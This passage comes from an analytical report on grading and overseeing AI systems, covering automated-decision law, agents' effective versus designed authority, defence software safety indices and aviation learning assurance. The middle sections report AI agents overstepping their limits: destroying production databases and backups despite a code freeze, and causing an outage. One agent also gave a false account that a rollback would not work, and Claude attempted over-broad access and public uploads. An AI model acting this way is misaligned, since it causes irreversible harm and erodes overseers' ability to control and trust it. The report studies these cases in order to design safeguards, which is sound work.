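| GDPR Article 22 | Probably not an automated decision | Probably an automated decision |
| M-25-21 | Debatable | High-impact |

The first three rules give the same answer for both departments. This does no harm here because the answer is the cautious one. The rules work less well when software has a small formal role but people follow it anyway. Suppose the temperature screen lists the hottest patient first, and tired nurses start treating patients in that order. The screen now determines the order of treatment, but its maker can still describe it as a display of facts.

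### What regulators can observe

Software's formal role is a useful test because a regulator can check it before anyone uses the software. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission warns that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a high-risk use if the provider's marketing promotes it.

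The provider makes the first judgment about the Article 6(3) exemption and records it in a public EU database. To save providers work, the 2026 amendment removed two items from that entry, including the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. Outsiders can still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on. Authorities can still demand the full assessment and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules, but they now have less information when choosing whom to investigate.

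How much people actually rely on the software can be observed only after they start using it, and the evidence is in the records of the hospital or bank using it. Federal agencies are well placed to apply OMB's test because they can examine their own staff's decisions, while a credit agency would have to ask its customers.

Even complete records can mislead. Suppose the triage score is right for 99% of patients, and a careful nurse corrects 80% of the wrong scores and never changes a right one. The share of scores that the nurse changes is:

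0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008

That is eight patients in a thousand. The chance that this nurse changes no scores among 200 patients is 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 20%. About one careful nurse in five would therefore have the same record as a nurse who never checks anything, and that share rises as the software improves.

High agreement with the software doesn't prove that reviewers rely on it either, because people can make the same mistakes without seeing its advice, as the family doctors in Cusacovich and colleagues' study often did. Planted errors would show whether reviewers rely on the software much faster than ordinary records would, but none of the five tests sets a rate at which reviewers must catch mistakes.

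### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

If a law requires only that a person take part in a decision, the cheapest way to comply is to hire someone to click "approve". Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each needs about 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. A real review of 15 minutes per application would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 14 people. At the same hourly wage, the real review would cost 90 times as much, though either would satisfy the law.

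Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization may try to avoid it by adding a clerk who approves everything. The SCHUFA judgment makes this workaround less reliable, since such a clerk draws strongly on the score, but someone has to prove it. The FDA's test instead gives makers an incentive to supply explanations that a clinician could read, whether or not anyone will. A page of sources is easy to add, and Chanda and colleagues found that sources can make doctors more willing to accept a wrong answer.

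The AI Act largely removes the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because adding one doesn't change the system's classification. Developers may instead try to pass off a recommendation as preparatory work, or split a system into parts that each seem harmless. The Commission's draft addresses splitting by assessing connected parts together, including AI agents that work together.

Under this approach, good human review does not change a system's classification. A triage system is high-risk whether or not the hospital trains its nurses to challenge the score and gives them time to do it. The training still helps the hospital meet its duty of human oversight, and an authority assessing that duty can ask what the nurses actually do.

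## AI agents with more authority than their assigned category

A triage score gains authority when nurses stop questioning it, but the software can still only produce a score. An AI agent's authority can grow in more ways. Designed authority is the control over outcomes that a system's designers intended and recorded. Effective authority is the control the system has in practice, given its permissions, its tools and how people actually supervise it. A control category based on designed authority is wrong if the system's effective authority is greater.

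Suppose a town's water utility has an agent that reads sensor logs and suggests which pumps to repair. Bad water can kill, so the severity is catastrophic. The agent's advice is influential (category 4), which gives a criticality index of 3. But the technician who installed the agent reused an old account that can also change the chlorine dose. If nothing would stop a wrong dose before the water reached homes, the agent has category 1 authority and its index should be 1. The engineers graded the agent by its job description, so they never analysed its design or code.

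### Three incidents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was supposed to change nothing, but it still had write access to the production database and deleted the live data there. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but separating the databases helps protect live data whatever the cause of the deletion.

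The second case comes from PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, recounts how a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in April 2026. The agent was working on a staging system, a copy used for testing, when it sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token PocketOS had created for routine work on internet domains. Crane did not know that the token could also delete live storage, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026). Railway's system asked for no confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, so PocketOS's newest remaining backup was three months old. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to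 more cases.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, asked a coding agent called Kiro to make some changes. It reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and AWS did not require a second person to review its changes until after the incident, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon replied that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and blamed a misconfigured role, not AI. Both accounts can be true, because a misconfigured role can give an agent more authority than anyone intended.

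### Permissions broader than the task

Conventional software often has permissions it doesn't need. A payroll program may run under an account that can delete the whole database, but if the program contains no delete command, the permission goes unused unless an attacker takes over. Engineers can search the code to confirm that the command is absent. An AI agent writes its commands as it works, so it might take any action its account permits.

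Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. Either could have had the same permissions, but a script deletes an environment only if someone has written it to do so. People are a closer comparison, since many employees could destroy something important and almost none do. Shajari attributes this partly to professional duty, supervision and the prospect of losing their jobs, and notes that some of these restraints have no simple equivalent for agents. A company that gives an agent an employee's account therefore gives it the employee's permissions without many of the restraints that made them safe.

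### Tools that reach other systems

Engineers normally list a conventional program's connections to other systems and examine what could go wrong at each one. The list stays correct until someone changes the program or a system it connects to. Engineers can't make such a list for an agent with a web browser or a command line, because the agent can use either tool to contact any system that responds.

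Limits on tools can also restrict an agent less than they appear to. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write rules that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed every command by June 2026. Another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything.

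An agent's authority also depends on what the receiving system does with its output. Suppose the water utility's work-order software automatically shuts down any pump that a work order marks as dangerous. If the agent files its suggestions as work orders, it can shut down pumps even though its own tools include no pump controls.

### Work passed to sub-agents

Some agents divide a job among sub-agents, which are separate model runs with their own instructions. Engineers have reviewed the code of a conventional program and its subroutines, but an agent writes its sub-agents' instructions as it works and may leave out a restriction that a person gave it. The water utility's engineer might say "suggest repairs, but don't change any settings", and the agent might then tell a sub-agent to fix the low pressure at station 4. If the sub-agent uses the agent's account, it can change the settings and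 has no instruction against doing so.

The engineer may see only the first agent's summary, and the company that supplies the model may not see the whole chain either. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic, its publisher, cannot reliably link the separate requests that customers' agents send to its models into sessions. An owner can reduce the problem by treating delegation as a separate permission, as Shajari does, and by giving each sub-agent an account with narrower permissions than its parent's.

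### Approval that becomes habit

A person supervising an AI agent may see dozens of approval requests in an afternoon, and can often turn the requests off. By contrast, a soldier who has to close a firing switch before a gun can shoot uses it only when someone wants to fire, and can't set it to close itself.

Anthropic measured how often people turned on full automatic approval in Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

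That may be a sensible way to supervise slow or reversible work, but it offers little protection when the agent can wipe a database in nine seconds. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. In 32% of cases, users stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Human involvement was also lower on harder work. Among requests from business customers' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

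Even users who leave approval on approve 97% of requests for single actions, though they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers with no stake in the project may have been less careful than engineers protecting their own systems, but the fall suggests that habit also played a part.

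An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. One might hope to get the best of both by having a person approve whatever the automated check lets through, but the counts suggest otherwise:

commands that auto mode missed: 1,053 − 937 = 116
of these, commands that the testers refused: 6

The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Engineers who treated the checks as independent would greatly overestimate how much protection the testers add.

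### How much work passes between checks

The cost of a missed check depends partly on how much the agent does before the next one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluator METR, find that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, so the growth over a year is:

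2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

If a company checks only finished tasks and always gives its model the longest tasks it can manage, each check will cover about ten times as much work as it did a year earlier.

The hours measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would get through 27 hours of human work in under five and a half hours. An engineer who started the agent after lunch could come back in the evening to work that would take a colleague more than three working days, with an even chance that the agent had failed.

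Outside METR's tests, the figures may be much lower. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time holds up well, but that systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's trend, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work.

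People also give agents less freedom than the agents could use. In Anthropic's study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so it probably came partly from users' growing trust. An agent's effective authority can therefore increase without any change to the agent.

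### Updates that change behaviour

When programmers change conventional software, they can compare the new code with the old, find the affected functions and repeat the relevant tests. A new version of an AI model may differ from the old one in every internal number, and comparing them doesn't show which behaviours have changed. The customer may also be unable to control when the model changes, since the developer often runs it on its own computers.

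Some agents change without an update. Shajari cites research systems that revise their own instructions, memory and skills while in use, and argues that permission given before such a change should not automatically carry over.

A vendor can also change how an agent is supervised. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Unless users had chosen another setting, its automated check replaced their approval of individual actions. Judging by Anthropic's experiment, this probably made most users safer. But a company that had justified a lower control category by saying its staff approved every action would have had to grade the agent again, even if the model was the same.

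### Actions that nobody listed

A faulty conventional program can surprise its makers, but everything it does comes from instructions they wrote, which they can examine. A learned system can put ordinary commands together into a plan that no engineer considered. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices, all of which auto mode stopped:

- Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control.
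- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.

In at least the first two, Claude was trying to finish its assigned task. If defence engineers graded such an agent function by function, their list would include "set up billing access" but not "give someone control of everything", so the dangerous action would have no index.

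Most actions cannot do this kind of damage. In a sample of 998,481 actions by business customers' agents, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, including emails to customers. That is still about 8,000 actions, and an engineer could not tell from an agent's job description which jobs would lead to them.

### Grading what an agent can reach

Engineers don't need to predict an agent's plans if they grade everything it can do. They list the agent's accounts, tools and network connections, and work out the most harmful action each one permits. Then they ask what could stop that action, counting only protections the agent cannot change. A password the agent doesn't have counts, unlike an instruction such as Lemkin's code freeze.

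Let R be the set of actions that remain possible after these outside limits, and I(a) the criticality index of action a. Then:

index of the account = the minimum of I(a) over all a in R

The lowest number applies because index 1 demands the most work. For the water utility's agent, the grades might be:

| Permission | Most harmful action | What could stop it | Control category | Criticality index |
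| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read sensor logs | Fail to mention a dying pump | The operators' own alarms | 4 | 3 |
| File work orders | Send a crew to shut down the wrong pump | The crew's own checks, and a standby pump that starts by itself | 3 | 2 |
| Change the chlorine dose | Poison the supply | Nothing in time | 1 | 1 |

The account's index is 1, even if the agent has never changed the dose. Removing permission to change it raises the index to 2. If the utility also gives log reading its own account, that function has an index of 3. Grading each function separately is therefore reliable only if the functions have separate accounts, since an agent that reads logs with a powerful account can do everything the account allows.

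Limits outside the agent can lower the grade without reducing the work the agent does. Suppose losing the PocketOS database would have cost $2 million, which is critical on the defence scale. Because deletion was instant and there was no separate backup, the agent was in category 1 and its index was 1. A 48-hour delay that the agent cannot cancel gives people time to notice and reverse the deletion, so the function moves to category 2 and its index to 2. A backup held by another company, under credentials the agent lacks, would protect the data even if nobody noticed the deletion for a week.

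This grade depends on permissions and external limits, so it doesn't need to change every time the developer releases a new model. But earlier test results may no longer apply, and engineers should check that a more capable model can't get around the limits.

An agent needs a new grade when it gains a tool or a wider permission, when a limit is removed, or when a connected system changes, such as when a host adds a delete function to existing tokens. Shajari separates changes that could affect an agent's authority from those that actually do, so engineers can start with a quick check and redo the full assessment only when necessary. Old approvals also need checking. In Shajari's example, an agent's trading limit falls while its order is waiting in a queue. Each approval has a version number, and the system that carries out the order rejects it if that number is out of date.

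### What grading by reach costs

Someone has to find out what every credential can do, and this may not be documented anywhere convenient. PocketOS could not have learned from its token's name and purpose that the token could delete live storage. Its engineers also couldn't have narrowed the token if Railway offered no narrower kind. gu-log notes that nothing limited the token to one environment. Hosting companies would therefore have to do part of the work by offering narrower tokens and describing them accurately.

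Regrading takes time too. An agent with 20 tools, each of which changes twice a year, would need 40 new assessments a year, or 80 working days at two days each. If a one-hour check of each change shows that only one in five could affect the agent's authority, and only those get a full assessment, the total falls to about 21 days. That is manageable for a water utility but a lot for a small company like PocketOS.

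Narrow permissions also interrupt useful work. Of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access. Each permission an owner removes may add to those stops, and users who tire of them may give the agent a more powerful account. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks turned off. Greater freedom may also make users more productive. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than others, though the more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it.

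The hardest cases are agents that need a dangerous permission to do their job. An agent that clears out old test databases must be able to delete databases, and a simple permission would also let it delete ones that people still need. Auto mode uses a learned classifier to try to judge such actions in context, for example by checking whether a code upload is going to a public or a private site. But the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so auto mode can't by itself justify a much lower grade. The owner could instead let the agent propose deletions and have a conventional program carry them out. That program could refuse to delete any database that someone has used in the past month, and it would be short enough for engineers to read every line.

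## Why the required development tasks do not fit trained models

Engineers can read every line of a short program that guards a database, but they learn much less from reading a trained model. At criticality index 1, the defence scheme requires them to analyse a function's requirements, architecture, design and code, and then test its safety in depth. Werner, Schumeg and colleagues say in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* that the aim is software with controls where necessary and fully deterministic behaviour.

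Suppose a robot delivers dangerous packages. Programmers wrote the rule for when it releases a package, but a neural network recognises the recipient in images from the robot's camera. A neural network is made up of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and passes on the sum. A training program sets the weights.

### What each task shows

Engineers can write a requirement for the release rule, such as "release the package only when the robot has stopped", and trace it to the code that implements it. They can also look for code that serves no requirement. They can require the network to recognise the recipient 99.9% of the time, but they can't write down what the recipient looks like in the rain or half hidden by a parked car. The training images have to supply that definition, so any case missing from the images is in effect missing from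 the requirements.

Architecture analysis fits better, at least for the system around the network. It shows which parts of the software can reach the release mechanism, which sensors feed the network and what the network's output controls. Inside the network, it shows only the number and arrangement of the layers, and nobody assigned each layer a job that engineers could check separately.

An engineer can follow the steps in the release rule's design and predict its answer. The network's design describes its size and how the developers trained it. Size and training affect how well the network learns, but the design doesn't include the method it ends up using to tell two people apart.

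Code analysis has the same problem. The release rule is in the code, but the code that runs the network is general-purpose arithmetic that would work just as well with weights trained to recognise trucks. Even with access to all the weights, a reviewer would be unlikely to find the ones that make the robot confuse two neighbours.

Safety testing transfers best because it needs only inputs and outputs, but engineers can conclude less from each test of a trained model. If the release rule treats every speed above zero alike, engineers can use a test at 2 km/h to predict what will happen at 3 km/h, and they can confirm this in the code. A network that recognises someone in 1,000 photographs may still fail on the next one because the person is wearing a hat.

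Engineers can partly make up for this by searching for failures instead of waiting for them. Werner and colleagues describe a program that searched for ways to make a neural network fail at following another car in a driving simulation. It found some manoeuvres by the lead car that made the network's car hit it, and others that made the network's car leave the road. A separate search also found bad steering decisions, but only in situations outside the simulation's feasible conditions. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none.

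Engineers have no reliable way to predict how an image classifier will label a new image. Defence writers often describe this problem as nondeterminism. Devoid and Middendorf's *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* defines a nondeterministic algorithm as one that can return different results for the same input. Many chatbots fit this definition because they select their words partly at random, but an image classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same image every time.

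### Testing each condition in the code

The armed services' software safety guide gives modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict measure of code coverage, as an example of the code-level work at index 1. A decision is a true-or-false expression in the code, and its conditions are the true-or-false parts that make it up. A set of tests achieves MC/DC if it shows that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

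Suppose the robot's release rule is:

release = A and (B or C)

A means that the robot has stopped, B that the recipient's badge matches, and C that a remote operator has confirmed the recipient. There are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: stopped | B: badge matches | C: operator confirms | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
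| 2 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | False | True | False | No |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A, and their results differ. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and tests 2 and 3 for C. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Ten conditions therefore need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

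Full coverage doesn't prove that code is correct, even when people wrote it. Suppose a programmer misplaces the brackets and types "(A and B) or C". The robot will then release the package while walking if the operator confirms the recipient. All four tests still give the expected answers and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. An engineer who compares the code with the requirement has a good chance of noticing the mistake, which is one reason to review code as well as test it.

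### Why one image can cover a whole network

The code that runs a trained network is short and repetitive. In a common design, it does this for each neuron:

total = bias + (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2) + …
if total < 0, output 0; otherwise, output total

The bias is another number learned in training. The program repeats these steps for every neuron in every layer, whatever the image shows. The only decision has one condition, "total < 0". An ordinary image will make some totals negative and others positive, so a single image can run every line and achieve full MC/DC on this code. A complete program would also have lines that the image doesn't reach, such as those that handle a broken camera.

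The same image would probably give the same coverage even if the weights were random and the robot couldn't recognise anyone, because MC/DC checks the decisions programmers wrote, and the robot's ability to tell people apart is in the weights.

Testers could instead record the pattern of which neurons output zero and which don't. A network with 100 such neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, far too many to test. Even testing every pattern would not be conclusive, because images of two different people can produce the same pattern with different totals.

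Testing every possible image is impractical. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Engineers can't test every input to most hand-written programs either, but they can use the code to work out which inputs the program treats alike.

### The Navy's delivery robots

The US Navy's ordnance safety office, which wanted guidance for weapons that use AI, funded an early study of the problem. For *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) worked with Loren Edwards on a fictional programme based on real naval research to see where the usual safety analysis failed.

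In the scenario, pickup trucks carry two identical robots part of the way to a recipient, and the robots walk the rest. They follow satellite navigation until they are near the recipient, and then a neural network takes over. It steers around obstacles and looks for the recipient's side profile among other people, some of whom look similar. The developers trained it largely on synthetic images. The packages are hazardous and valuable, so giving one to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap.

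Another learned function adjusts the robots' speed and direction so that they arrive together. The recipient won't wait after the first delivery, so a late robot might give its package to someone else. A mission planner that uses simpler kinds of machine learning chooses the robots and routes.

The first half of the defence procedure worked as usual. Nagy and Sivapragasam found that engineers assign the severity, control category and criticality index in the same way whether or not a function uses AI. This makes sense, because a package delivered to the wrong person does the same harm regardless of who or what misidentified the recipient.

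Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that all of the tasks required at index 1 would "likely be impossible" to complete for a learned function. The ordnance safety office had also asked what it means to analyse architecture, design or code when "even the developer has limited understanding on how the neural network works".

The word "likely" is appropriate because the team had finished analysing the designs of its AI functions but was still building them. It reached its conclusion by comparing the required tasks with how such functions work, not by making a full attempt to complete the tasks. The comparison is persuasive for neural networks but weaker for one of the mission planner's functions, a simple statistical classifier with 17 inputs and five possible answers. If each input were a yes or no, the classifier would consist of 85 probabilities and five overall frequencies, which an engineer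 could read in an afternoon.

The conference slides *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) compare an AI system to a person who needs the right training to succeed at a critical task most of the time. The comparison suggests a different kind of evidence, like that used to qualify a military pilot. The military checks the pilot's training and watches them fly rather than inspecting their brain.

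### The test for AI and the six recommendations

The Navy team also needed a rule for deciding which functions require special treatment. A function gets one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they built it from a sample of a larger population. A function that scores 1 or 2 is an "AI type" function.

The test avoids arguments about what counts as AI, but it covers too much. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, gives the example of an algorithm that calculates a time from an average speed instead of the actual speeds. The approximation can cause errors, but engineers can analyse such a program in the ordinary way. A better test for this purpose would be whether engineers can predict what the function will do by reading its design and code.

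The study made six recommendations:

1. Apply the AI test to every safety-significant function and record which algorithm it will use. For a deep neural network, check whether there is enough training data and, if not, whether the developers considered a simpler method.
2. Ask whether conventional code could do the job, perhaps by dividing the problem into smaller groups of cases.
3. Justify the function's autonomy. Developers should document whether a person or conventional technology could check it. If not, they should describe its weaknesses and its training data, and say whether outsiders will review them.
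4. Record the hazards of AI functions in much the same kind of table as those of other functions.
5. Sort the required tasks by their focus, and ask whether the training prepared the function for corrupted data from other parts of the system.
6. Examine whether the training data arrives in the same form as the data in service, for example from one combined source or several separate ones.

The second recommendation probably takes the least work to follow. If developers can list every input and the right answer to each, they don't need machine learning and can write a program that engineers know how to check.

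### Later work on rigor for AI

Nagy turned the Navy research into fourteen tasks covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing, and presented them in conference slides for the *Tips for CDRLs/requirements* paper (Nagy, 2022). Some repeat the 2021 recommendations. Others are standard checks on learned systems, such as setting aside test data before any developer uses it and counting how often the model confuses one category with another. One task is to determine how often important information is missing from the training data, since a sensor or radio link may fail in service.

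The tasks have five levels of confidence, which closely resemble the defence scheme's levels of rigor. The top level covers all five stages of development, the second omits code, the third also omits algorithm design, and the fourth covers only requirements and testing. The second level already includes all fourteen tasks, and the first also applies six of them at the code stage. Three of those six concern the training data, so Nagy has largely replaced the analysis of code with the analysis of data.

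Nagy (2021) defends this emphasis in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, arguing that studying a model's outputs or weights may give insights, while measuring its training data gives facts. But those facts are about the data, and two networks trained on the same images can still make different mistakes. In addition, many of the fourteen tasks are discussion questions with no pass mark, so a developer could answer them all and still have a poor model.

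The Army's aviation safety office took a different approach. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for examining how the parts of a system control one another. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each process. Then they look for unsafe actions and their possible causes. It can be unsafe for the system to take an action, fail to take it, take it at the wrong time or continue it for the wrong length of time.

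Engineers can use STPA on the delivery robot without understanding its network. They would find that releasing the package too early is unsafe, so the release mechanism must receive information about whether the robot has stopped. When the Army applied the method to its future helicopters and related systems, it found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. STPA can improve the requirements and architecture, but it can't show that the network will recognise the right person. Mutuel describes it as a possible approach but "not a complete solution".

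The Army office had also begun to revise its software safety regulation for AI, including the criteria for severity and control authority. The Navy team had seen no need to change those steps. Both could be right, because the Army was looking at networks of aircraft, drones and operators, where it is harder to tell which system has control.

The U.S. Air Force's advisory for aircraft programmes, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), acknowledges that learned functions typically don't meet all its expectations for verifying software. It says that programmes may need special architectures and tailored criteria, and should consult Air Force experts early, but it leaves each programme to work out how to fill the gap.

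The standard itself has been slower to change. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the cover letter of a January 2021 draft revision, which called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft included a separate criticality index for AI, but the index was unfinished. *Defense Acquisition University Courses on Artificial Intelligence and System Safety Engineering* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes later Pentagon plans to teach safety engineers about such an index and how to identify evidence that developers completed the AI tasks.

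Newer guidance gives more attention to testing. A guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) advises programmes to involve testers from the start of development and to keep evaluating a model as developers refine it. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to check a system's properties, to supplement physical tests. Yet DefenseScoop (2026) found that in January 2026 the web page on AI assurance from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office still read only "coming soon".

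### Giving the AI less authority

The Navy team's main advice was to give the AI function less authority until someone develops better methods of analysis. Suppose the robots carried each package in a locked box that opened only after a badge reader and a keypad had both confirmed the recipient. The network would still find the person, but it couldn't hand over the package. If the protections were independent, the function would move to category 3 and its index would change to 2, so engineers would no longer have to analyse its code.

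They still have to analyse its architecture and design, and the Navy's safety office had asked what that means for a neural network. Giving the network less authority therefore solves only part of the problem. To avoid design analysis too, the function would need an index of 3. For a catastrophic hazard, that means category 4, where the network could only advise.

Safety also depends on whether the safeguards fail independently, and AI models often make the same mistakes. Suppose the network mistakes a stranger for the recipient once in 100 encounters, and the designers replace the badge reader and keypad with a second network that has the same error rate. If the networks' mistakes are independent, both will accept a stranger once in 10,000 encounters. But if the second network, trained on the same synthetic images, repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, both will accept a stranger 60 times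 in 10,000. A badge reader is a better check because a hat or heavy rain that confuses the camera does not affect the badge.

Many AI functions have no equivalent of a badge. Nagy and Sivapragasam point out that an AI system may be the only one that reviews the data and makes decisions from it. If a classifier picks out trucks in drone video, the only available check may be a person looking at the same blurred picture. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), which sets safety rules for an Air Force test centre, limits how much credit engineers may give to such a check. It puts the chance of human error in safety-critical work at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If a major safeguard relies on a person, engineers can't rate the mishap as less likely than level C, which the defence standard calls "occasional".

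Some software also needs the authority to act without confirmation. Software that intercepts a missile, for example, may have no time to wait for it, so the software stays in category 1, and a senior official must accept the unfinished code analysis as a high risk. A network that passed a million realistic tests would get the same rating as one that passed a hundred if the required analysis was unfinished for both, so the official would need other information to tell them apart.

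### The code around the model

The conventional tasks still work for the hand-written code around a model. In the Navy's scenario, a separate function switches the robot from satellite navigation to the neural network at a set distance from the recipient. If it switches too early, the network may have to recognise people much farther away than those in its training images. Engineers can analyse the switching code and use MC/DC to measure how thoroughly their tests exercise its logic. They can do the same for the code that prepares camera images, where swapping the red and blue values could make a good network fail.

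The training program deserves similar scrutiny, although it never runs on the robot. A bug that mislabels one training image in 50 could cause errors in the weights that remain after programmers fix the bug. The Navy's ordnance safety office asked whether training code needed rigor of its own, and this kind of bug is a good reason to think it does.

Conventional code can also limit what a model does. Devoid and Middendorf recommend guardrails, which are usually software controls that block outputs outside specified limits. These work well when engineers can define a dangerous output without relying on the model, such as a walking speed above a set maximum. Engineers can't define "the wrong person" that way unless the robot has another means of identification.

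Devoid and Middendorf do not consider ordinary software safety work enough for AI, so they add separate analyses of the data, the model, the conditions in which it will operate and its role in the wider system. Without these analyses, a programme could truthfully report that it had reviewed every line of the robot's code and achieved full MC/DC, even if the robot often mistook a neighbour for the recipient. A safety report should therefore present the evidence for the model separately from the evidence for the code. Civil aviation authorities have begun to work out what the evidence for the model should include.

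## Learning assurance as a replacement for requirements-based rigor

The most developed answer so far comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, sets out a method called learning assurance, which consists of planned activities on data, training and testing meant to justify confidence in a learned system. Developers still write requirements for the whole system. For the part that learns, they must show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model works on data not used in training and in adverse conditions.

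### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each layer against the requirements it came from. EASA and Daedalean, a company that makes vision systems for aircraft, turned the V into a W in a joint project in 2020 and developed the idea in a second project (EASA and Daedalean, 2021). The first half of the W covers the data, the training and the trained model. The second half covers moving the model to the aircraft's computer and checking it there.

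The second project's example was Daedalean's camera system for detecting other aircraft, according to Avionics International (2021). Suppose a company builds a similar system to warn the pilots of small aircraft about nearby traffic.

The company first writes the requirements and defines the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work and has been shown to work. For the whole system, the domain might specify altitudes, times of day, weather and types of aircraft. For the learned part, the company adds conditions that affect the camera, such as brightness and blur from vibration. Some ranges depend on others, since a camera can see an airliner from much farther away than a glider. The system must also detect when it has left its domain. This step produces a plan for learning assurance, a set of requirements, and an expert-reviewed list of conditions and ranges.

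Next, the data requirements specify the accuracy and resolution of the images, how people should label them, and how to trace each one to its source and protect it from corruption. The images must also suit the period when the system will be used, so a collection made before delivery drones became common might be out of date. The evidence is a written standard that someone else can check the images against.

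The company then collects and labels the images and divides them into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to compare its versions, and it keeps the test set for the end. EASA prefers test data from the real world, with synthetic data to fill gaps such as conditions at the limits of safe flight. The Navy's delivery robot, whose training images are largely synthetic, would therefore still need real images for its test.

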